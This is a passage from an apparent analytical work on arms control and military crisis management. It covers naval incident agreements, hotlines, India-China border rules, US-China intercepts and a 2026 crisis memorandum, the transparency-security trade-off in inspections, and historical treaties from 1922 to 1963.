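Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations in the same city four days after the navies signed their agreement. The Basic Principles became a source of grievance within a few years, while the naval agreement kept working into the 1980s. The general state of relations can't explain that difference. The naval agreement, however, required much less. Neither side had to give up influence anywhere, and both navies wanted to avoid losing ships and sailors for nothing.

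When that shared interest is missing, the same rules are much less effective. In March 2023 Russian fighter jets dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, and one of them hit its propeller. The Americans then brought the drone down in the sea, and Russia's defence minister gave the fighter pilots awards.

### The hotline

Rules for captains are of little use if their governments cannot reach each other quickly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Khrushchev's letter of October 26, 1962 took about eleven hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to Washington. Two days later he had his reply to Kennedy broadcast on the radio to save time.

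The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it began working that August. It used a pair of teleprinter lines rather than a telephone, and each side wrote in its own language. Writing gave translators time to work and leaders time to think, and it reduced the risk of a careless remark.

The hotline had its first serious test in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson on the first morning, and the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, which Israel said was a mistake. American carriers sent planes towards the ship, and Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

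Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten action, including military action, if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast, and a ceasefire took hold that day. The hotline conveyed the threat faster and more clearly, which may have helped both leaders understand how serious the situation was, but it did not make them friendlier.

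Presidents also used the hotline during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. President Carter demanded that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for them, although Soviet forces had just killed the Afghan president. A hotline lets leaders explain an accident quickly, but they can also use it to mislead a rival.

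This makes it hard to judge the forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected for a crisis network, which the experts expected to cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent and the superforecasters by 15 per cent. If the network prevented half of the catastrophes that start with an accident or a misunderstanding, and no others, such catastrophes would have to make up 50 per cent of the total risk for the experts to be right, and 30 per cent for the superforecasters. The experts' figure seems high, particularly since the United States and Russia already have a link. The best arguments for a network are that it would cost little and that other pairs of rivals have worse links.

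### Fighting without guns in the Himalayas

India and China have used conduct rules along a land border they have never agreed on. They fought a war over it in 1962. In 1967 they fought with artillery at two mountain passes, and more than 80 Indian soldiers died, along with over 300 Chinese soldiers by Indian estimates.

In 1993 India and China promised to respect the Line of Actual Control, which roughly separates the territory each side holds, and not to use force along it. A 1996 agreement bars both sides from opening fire or setting off explosives within two kilometres of the line, and normally requires combat aircraft to stay at least ten kilometres away.

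The governments disagreed about where the line was. The 1996 agreement called for them to exchange maps, but they exchanged them only for the short middle section before the process stalled. Soldiers knew which weapons they could not use, but they had no agreed line for judging who was trespassing. Patrols from both sides therefore kept walking to the edge of the territory they claimed and meeting each other there.

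In the spring of 2020 China moved large numbers of troops towards the disputed border in Ladakh, in India's far north, and India sent reinforcements. On the night of June 15 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought for hours in the Galwan Valley with stones, iron bars and clubs studded with nails. Twenty Indian soldiers died. China later acknowledged four deaths on its side, though some outside estimates are higher. India's foreign minister said that the Indian soldiers had been carrying guns but had followed the long-standing practice of not using them.

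It is impressive that armed men held their fire while watching their comrades die. Gunfire could easily have brought in artillery, as in 1967, and both countries now had nuclear weapons. But those weapons also gave commanders a reason for caution, so the rules may only partly explain the restraint. The rules might also have made the fight more likely, because soldiers who are confident that nobody will shoot have less reason to avoid a brawl. The rules also did not prevent the build-up, which was a deliberate decision.

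The restraint weakened afterwards. India allowed its commanders to authorise firearms in exceptional circumstances, and in September 2020 soldiers fired warning shots, the first gunfire on the border in 45 years. Generals held 21 rounds of talks before the two countries agreed in October 2024 on patrols at Depsang and Demchok, the last two places where troops were still blocking each other. Troops pulled back within days, and patrols resumed. Elsewhere in Ladakh the two armies kept buffer zones that neither side patrols, and tens of thousands of extra soldiers stayed near the line. The buffer zones may be more useful than the ban on guns, because they keep soldiers apart instead of relying on their restraint when they meet.

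### American and Chinese forces

The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime consultation in January 1998. It provided for regular meetings but, unlike the 1972 agreement, contained no rules for ships or pilots. In December 2000 American officials complained that Chinese fighters were flying too close to American reconnaissance planes.

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. In the first hours, American officials struggled to reach anyone in China who would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days and released them after the American ambassador signed a letter saying that the United States was very sorry for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

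In November 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on rules of behaviour for ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. Pilots are supposed to keep a safe distance, say what they are doing and avoid rude gestures. As written, the rules cover much the same ground as the 1972 agreement.

| | United States and Soviet Union, 1972 | United States and China, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Binding agreement | Non-binding memorandum |
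| Who watches whom | Both navies follow each other around the world | Mostly American forces near China |
| What it leaves out | Submerged submarines, for the most part | Coast guards and the fishing boats that China uses as a militia |
| Yearly review | Usually continues when relations are bad | China has cancelled meetings in protest |

The rules did not prevent a sharp increase in close calls. In October 2023 the Pentagon said Chinese pilots had carried out more than 180 risky or coercive intercepts of American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous ten years. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300. In December 2022 a Chinese fighter flew within about six metres of the nose of an American reconnaissance plane, though China blamed the American pilot.

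These counts, like the Cold War ones, come from one side and leave out how often the aircraft met. A research group in Beijing counted about 1,000 American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea in 2023. If that year was typical, most flights passed without an intercept the Pentagon considered risky, although the two counts cover different areas.

American officials reported far fewer risky intercepts after President Biden met Xi in November 2023, although the written rules had not changed. Most likely, China's leaders had wanted the intercepts as a form of pressure and then decided to reduce them. If so, more detailed rules would have made little difference in the two years before the meeting.

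Chinese leaders have also repeatedly closed the channels for discussing such incidents. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled calls between regional commanders, talks between the defence ministries and the maritime consultation meetings. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

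Contacts resumed late that year, and Austin spoke to China's new defence minister in April 2024. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) described the conversation as one of many through which American officials were trying to improve relations. In November the minister declined to meet Austin after American arms sales to Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first breakdown in talks in a year.

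A government can show anger by refusing to talk, and this does it no harm unless there is an accident while communication is cut off. But governments are most likely to be angry when tension is high, which is also when they most need to talk.

### Whether rules make spying safer

China has a more serious reason than anger to object to rules that make military encounters safer, since they would mainly help the United States. American planes and ships regularly collect intelligence close to China's coast, while Chinese forces do much less of this near the United States. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why such incidents happened near China and not near other countries, and said the best way to prevent them was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away. According to American officials, their Chinese counterparts compare crisis rules to giving a seat belt to a speeding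 driver.

Suppose a rule halves the chance of a collision on each surveillance flight, and the United States responds by flying twice as often. The total risk of a collision would stay the same, and China would face twice as much surveillance. China would also lose some bargaining power, since the risk of a collision is one of the few ways it can discourage the flights without shooting.

Americans reply that military ships and aircraft may legally operate beyond the territorial sea, which ends 12 nautical miles from the coast. This is the prevailing reading of international law, but China claims more control than it allows over foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles. Americans also point out that Chinese forces use the same freedom. In 2014, for example, a Chinese spy ship watched a naval exercise near Hawaii.

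The other part of the reply is that the United States would fly anyway. More than 180 risky intercepts in two years did not stop the flights, which supports this, so the seat-belt comparison seems weak as a prediction. But the Chinese are right that the benefits are lopsided, and the Soviet navy had a better reason to cooperate because it did a lot of spying of its own. China may come to value these rules more as its navy operates further from home. For now, an agreement that limited the flights in return for safer intercepts would be a fairer trade, but Washington has shown little interest in one.

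### The memorandum of 2026

In September 2026 China seemed to want a new agreement. After Xi's visit to Washington, Beijing announced that the Chinese and US militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The announcement also included a separate channel for incidents involving AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, noted that the Chinese statement gave few details.

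A Taiwanese commentary in yam News, *東海、台海、南海緊張升溫 陸方改變態度將盡快簽署兩軍危機溝通與預防備忘錄* (2026), pointed out that the American list of results omitted the memorandum. The omission was odd, because the US military had wanted better channels for years. The commentary expected the memorandum to be signed soon, partly because Chinese forces were having more confrontations with their neighbours. It also considered it a good sign that, shortly before the summit, the American commander for the Indo-Pacific met the Chinese general whose command faces Taiwan. This was the first meeting at that level in two years.

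US and Chinese officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3. According to the American account, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they agreed that practical measures were important and discussed additional channels. The account does not mention a signing. In mid-November, Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. The negotiators were trying to reach agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

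That meeting ended without an announcement of a signed memorandum. On the same day, at a summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin, Xi called for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Naval officers held the yearly session under the 1998 agreement from November 18 to 20. China Military's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) describes a review of the 2014 rules and a discussion of topics for 2027, but does not mention the new memorandum.

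Neither government appeared to have announced signing the memorandum by December 5, 2026, so it was almost certainly still unsigned. The next obvious opportunity to sign it is the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Neither side has published the memorandum's text, and its value will depend on details that summit announcements tend to leave out. The memorandum would be more useful if it covered coast guards, named officers with the authority to answer a call at any hour, and committed both sides to keep talking during a dispute over Taiwan. China could still break that last commitment, as it could have broken a similar one in 2022. But its leaders might hesitate a little longer before cutting off contact if doing so meant breaking a promise as well as showing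 anger.

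## How limits on a weapon work, and why inspection is the main obstacle

Even careful captains and pilots can't remove the dangers that come from the weapons themselves. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (2005) argued that destabilising weapons had made the Cold War more dangerous than the political quarrel alone would have.

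### How weapons make war more likely

The advantage of striking first depends more on the kind of weapons each side has than on the number. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and one warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires 50 missiles destroys about 40 and has 50 left against the defender's 60. If every missile carries five, the attacker can fire 40 missiles and aim two warheads at each silo. That destroys about 96 missiles and leaves the attacker with 60 against the defender's 4.

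Halving both forces would still leave the attacker with an advantage. With 50 missiles each, the attacker would fire 20 and have 30 left against the defender's 2. Limiting each missile to one warhead would remove the advantage without reducing the number of missiles.

The advantage of striking first can lead even a peaceful state to attack. Suppose a state would lose nothing in peace, 60 in a war it starts, and 100 in a war its rival starts. It does better to attack once it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 60 per cent. If both sides' forces could survive a first strike, the state might lose 95 in a war it starts, and it would wait until it was 95 per cent sure that an attack was coming. Each side also knows the other is making this calculation, which gives it another reason to expect an attack.

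**Short decision times** make false alarms more dangerous. A missile from the American Midwest takes about half an hour to reach Moscow. In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles in West Germany could get there in about ten minutes, which would leave almost no time to check a warning. An agreement can give leaders more time by banning such missiles or keeping them further away.

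Hidden capabilities lead rivals to prepare for the worst. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. Agreements can require states to report their forces and not to hide them. But some secrecy is useful, because an enemy can't destroy a missile submarine that it can't find.

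When a weapon **shifts power** quickly, a cap can slow the shift, as in the earlier example of a rising state.

Schelling warned that it is often hard to tell which limits would help. A reconnaissance satellite can warn a defender or find targets for an attacker. A ban on nuclear tests could keep an attacker unsure whether its missiles would destroy underground silos, but it could also stop both sides from developing forces that are easier to protect. The analysis behind a treaty might be out of date by the time governments signed it.

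He also warned that narrow agreements tend to favour one side. Suppose one limit benefits A by 5 and harms B by 2, while another does the reverse. The side it harms would reject each limit on its own, but both sides gain 3 from the pair. Splitting a rivalry into small, well-defined problems makes each easier to analyse but can leave the two sides with less to trade.

Other critics doubt that weapons are the main problem. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis observed that theories of arms control usually treat the two sides as interchangeable, whereas some wars start because one state is aggressive. A government facing such a state may want to be able to destroy the enemy's missiles, because that makes its threats to defend its allies more believable. But an aggressive state can also stumble into a war it does not want, so Jervis thought bitter enemies would still have some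 reason to cooperate.

### What a limit can cover

In 1961, Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the standard account of the purpose of arms control. They wanted potential enemies to cooperate to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it came, and reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it (Vaynman 2026, *Enemies in Agreement*). An agreement can therefore be worthwhile even if it only saves money.

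Governments often also use arms control to seek an advantage over the other side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies this as one of three purposes, along with disarmament and stability, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. An agreement can still succeed when one side seeks an advantage, as long as the other side gets something it values more.

| What the agreement limits | Example | What the other side has to check | Main weakness |
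|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons | Stocks and factories | Checking usually requires the most access |
| Testing | The 1963 partial test ban rules out nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Explosions, often from far away | States keep the weapons they already have |
| Deployment | The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit | Particular places | A state may be able to deploy quickly in a crisis |
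| Use | The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war | Attacks | The victim discovers a breach only after the harm |

A limit on possession gives the longest warning, because a state that breaks it still has to build the weapon. So it is the most useful kind of limit for guarding against a shift in power. A limit on use is much easier to check, but it does little to calm a government that fears a surprise attack.

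### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms races, like wars, are puzzling because both sides could do better by reaching an agreement. Two states that match each other's new weapons may end up no safer, and they could have saved the money by agreeing not to build them. Yet the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on its armed forces in 2016 (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, including terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, so such agreements are only somewhat more common than wars between states.

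The usual explanation for why states fail to agree on arms limits is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because it doesn't explain why states so often refuse inspections that could prove they aren't cheating.

In their model, state A worries that state B will build new weapons. In each period, A proposes a division of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to spend money on arming, which may fail. Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and arms, because a stronger state gets better offers. A then tolerates this, builds weapons of its own or attacks.

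In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives B better terms than it could otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends. A deal that relies only on A's own spies and satellites can work if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that A detects a round that fails. *S* is the surplus the deal creates, *G* is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, *k* is the cost of a round of arming, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, since B forfeits the surplus if the weapon appears or A detects the attempt, and the right side is B's expected gain.

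The faster B could build the weapon and the more the weapon would matter, the better A has to be at detecting it. For example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a total ban, partly because one hidden bomb matters far less when the other side has a hundred than when it has none.

If A's intelligence is too weak to catch B cheating, inspectors can make detection more likely. But they may also see where B's defences are thin, which would help A in a war. Because of this *transparency-security trade-off*, inspection must reveal enough to stop B from cheating, but not so much that A would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal.

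A simplified example shows how the need for inspection can rule out a deal. Suppose B gains 10 by cheating and loses 25 if caught. B will comply if the chance of detection is at least 40 per cent, because 0.4 × 25 = 10. Suppose also that the dispute is over something worth 100, and that without a deal A would be only just willing to keep the peace. The deal saves 8 in arms spending, and B lets A have all of it. Each percentage point that inspection adds to A's chance of winning a war is worth 1 to A, so A will keep the deal only if the inspection needed for a 40 per cent chance of detection adds no more than 8 points.

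A deal is possible only if every 10 points of detection add no more than 2 points to A's chance of winning. If they add 1 point, the necessary 40 per cent detection adds 4 points in total, which still allows a deal. If they add 3, the total is 12, and no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, cheating would only bring back the arms race that both sides would have had without a deal.

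Internal records show that governments worried about this trade-off. In 1951 the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It feared that France would lose faith in British protection if the French saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

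Public positions are less reliable evidence. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad.

The three cases are Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. Arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. This shows how much was at stake, but the trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of that spending, since some of those governments would have wanted more weapons even if inspection had been harmless.

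### Iraq after 1991

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. As the Arms Control Association explains, Iraq had to declare what it had, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, checked the declarations. The Council linked the end of economic sanctions to Iraq's compliance.

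Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme from inspectors until 1995, when the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed them. By 1996 it had no nuclear or biological weapons and had suspended both programmes, but it still obstructed the inspectors and planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman think Saddam blocked inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office in charge of concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office organised his bodyguards. Almost all the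 visits Iraq blocked were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) recounts that the inspections largely disarmed Iraq but convinced nobody outside the country that they had, and that American analysts came to assume Iraq was hiding weapons whenever it was evasive. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none.

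According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in the journal *International Security*, Iraq's leaders under Saddam also struggled with how much to reveal. Every admission about past weapons proved that they had lied before, so honesty could make the inspectors more suspicious.

Coe and Vaynman believe the Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off, which seems too confident. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and entered one of Saddam's palaces the following month, but the United States invaded anyway. By then many American leaders wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found. Iraq is good evidence that a state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspection, but weaker evidence that better inspection would have prevented the war. Iraq is also an extreme case, since few governments face a rival trying to overthrow them.

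### Dual-use technology

Iraq's palaces were a problem for inspectors because of what else was inside them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this problem worst. Nearly every military technology is *dual-use*, meaning it also has some civilian use, so the paper looks at two ways in which these technologies differ.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a commercial one. Distinguishability also depends on whether the two versions are developed and produced separately, whether militaries and civilians use them differently, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other.

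The other is *integration*, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies tend to be used more widely. Nuclear technology has a few important uses, at a small number of isolated sites. Aircraft and computers are widely used in both the military and the economy, so an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others, or learn valuable commercial secrets.

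In the simplified example, each of these can worsen the tradeoff between detecting violations and revealing information that would help in a war. If civilian and military versions look alike, inspectors need more visits to find a violation. If the technology is highly integrated, inspectors learn more of that information on each visit. Together, these could easily worsen the tradeoff from 1 point per 10 to 3 points per 10.

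| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, with few obstacles to checking. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements are possible if states avoid or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements need intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" in which agreements almost always fail. Examples: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

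Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964 but wanted inspections of both space and missile sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971 space rockets were bigger and took off from well-known launch pads, while missiles sat in silos. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the first limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972.

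Coe and Vaynman credit this change more to better satellites. Both things happened in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The Soviet Union also had fewer missiles than the United States in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it behind.

Satellites became harder to distinguish from weapons as their abilities grew. The early ones did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what they were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American space systems.

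Poor relations don't fully explain why the anti-satellite talks failed, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, while those talks were making little progress. But the Reagan administration had another reason to resist a ban, because it wanted to develop missile defences that might operate in space.

Nuclear technology shows that states will accept intrusive inspections if these do little damage to their security. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors in. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not seem to fear for their other military secrets. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow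 that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The results fit the theory well, but the test is not very demanding. Sixteen of the 29 cases are in one category, technologies that are easy to tell apart and have many uses, and only two are in the category with the best prospects. Vaynman and Volpe also already knew how the negotiations had ended when they classified the technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an agreement in the dead zone, but they count it as support because nobody could verify compliance. The Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale.

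They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that states limit observable uses of such technologies instead of possession.

### Ways round the trade-off

Satellites help because they can watch a rival without its permission. In the example, suppose satellites alone give A a 25 per cent chance of catching B. Inspectors then have to add only 15 points to that chance. Even at the higher rate, where every 10 points added by inspectors raise A's chance of winning by 3 points, A gains only 4.5 points, and the deal becomes possible again. Most arms control agreements date from after 1950, and Coe and Vaynman suspect that satellites and electronic eavesdropping are part of the reason.

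Better sensors can also worsen the trade-off between transparency and security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a talk by Vaynman, notes that tools such as very small satellites could expose targets as well as violations.

**Counting rules** limit something visible as a substitute for something that is hard to see. American satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not reliably count the missiles themselves, so negotiators in the early 1970s limited launchers. Later agreements counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, so nobody had to open each one to check. Such rules can miss what matters most, since a limit on launchers alone would let both rivals in the silo example keep five warheads on every missile.

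**Sensors and seals** can let inspectors check one fact while hiding everything else. In the early 1980s the United States wanted the right to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, until officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead let each side post inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants.

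The Soviet plant made a permitted missile whose first stage looked the same as that of a banned one. American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules permitted. The IAEA similarly uses seals that show when someone has opened a container without revealing what is inside.

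The treaty succeeded partly because of the scanner and partly because Soviet political leaders had concluded by 1986 that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and disorder, and that inspections would embarrass the military without weakening it much. Jervis thought political change inside the Soviet Union did more for arms control in these years than technical ingenuity.

A **neutral inspector** could see everything and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it not to cover up violations or leak secrets, and the CIA's infiltration of UNSCOM showed how quickly that trust can disappear.

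States can also **limit large, visible objects**. Between the world wars, the British navy expected to hear about any new foreign battleship without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide. Similarly, a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium is easier to check than a ban on turning them into bombs. The material comes from a few large plants that work slowly, whereas a state could assemble the bombs quickly at any military base.

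When a technology has many civilian uses, the object that inspectors can see may be too valuable to give up. Limits on tanks were hard to check in the 1930s because a car or tractor factory could switch to making them. The great powers could have solved this by banning all motor vehicles, as Coe and Vaynman point out, but their economies would have lost cars, lorries and tractors.

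## Which weapons great powers have managed to limit

States have tried to limit weapons for more than two thousand years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Of the 44 entries in their summary, they rate 24 as successful or generally successful and six as failures. Three were short-lived, three fell apart after the Cold War, five had mixed or partial results, and nobody knows how well the three oldest worked.

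Scharre and Lamberth think a limit's success depends above all on the weapon's military value, which governments weigh against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than poison gas, yet most countries have given up gas, while the nuclear powers have kept their bombs because no other weapon is as decisive. To be workable, a limit also needs a clear line, such as "no gas", that armies can respect even during a war. States must be able to see whether others comply, and it helps if only a few of them have to agree. Whether a limit is legally binding seems to have made little or no difference.

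The 24 successes are 59 per cent of the entries with a known result, but this is a poor guide to a new agreement's chances. An entry counts as a success if states held back, whether or not this made war less likely. Many entries concern cruel weapons of little military value, such as saw-backed bayonets, which are an easier test than weapons that great powers cared about. The five nuclear agreements from SALT I (1972) to New START (in force from 2011) count as a single success, and the review came out before Russia suspended New START. The list also leaves out most proposals that never became agreements.

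### Battleships, 1922

After World War I, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, finished or under construction. He named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return.

The resulting treaty of February 1922 fixed the total tonnage of *capital ships*, the largest warships, in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75 for Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. The five powers also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years and to limit aircraft carriers.

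Japan had asked for seven-tenths of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates, and in late November they learned that Japan would accept six-tenths if it had to. Hughes held out for that figure and got it. Bluffing often prevents rivals from reaching agreement, but in this case the Americans knew the lowest figure Japan would accept.

The conference also dealt with what the powers might fight over. In the Four-Power Treaty of December 1921, the United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a dispute. It replaced an alliance between Britain and Japan, which had led American planners to compare their fleet with the British and Japanese fleets combined. Under the new ratio, the United States would have had 5 to their 8. In the Nine-Power Treaty, these four countries, China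 and four others promised to respect China's independence and territory and to trade there on equal terms. Japan separately agreed to return the parts of Shandong province it had taken from Germany.

The naval treaty did not provide for inspections, so countries had to monitor each other from outside. They could count battleships well this way, but were less able to judge the size of smaller ships. Some Japanese cruisers were about a tenth heavier than the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

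Competition soon moved to those cruisers, because the treaty limited their size and guns but not how many a country could build. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to close this gap, which lasted until the London treaty of 1930. The Washington treaty also let Japan turn two unfinished capital ships into the aircraft carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

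The limits lasted 14 years and saved a lot of money, but they depended on the political settlement. The Nine-Power Treaty obliged its members only to talk if someone broke it, and nobody forced Japan out when it seized Manchuria in 1931. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the ratio. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the London treaty through over the navy's objections. Hamaguchi died the following year. Once Japan's leaders wanted to dominate China, a fleet designed to be safe only near home no longer met their needs. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

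### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up. The idea came from a State Department report, much of it by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs.

The report argued that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to keep judging whether each government-run plant was making fuel or preparing for bombs. If only the authority could own such plants, any national plant would itself be proof of a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a large lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

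President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that all countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance.

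Neither side could accept the other's proposed order of steps. This was a commitment problem, made worse because the United States already had the bomb. Under the American version, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. If the scheme then collapsed, the Americans would know how to build more and the Soviets would be years behind. Under the Soviet version, the United States would have had to give up its main counterweight to the Soviet army, with no way to detect a secret programme.

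Both governments kept working on nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, which was helped by spies inside the American project, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946. On December 30 a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

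BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* concludes that a spectacularly disruptive technology can turn radical ideas into official policy, especially in a crisis. That is true of American policy in 1946, but an agreement requires at least two governments. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb and Truman did not want to give up his own until he was sure that nobody else could make one.

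### Nuclear tests, 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty required much less. In 1954, radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Fallout frightened the public in many countries, and from 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests.

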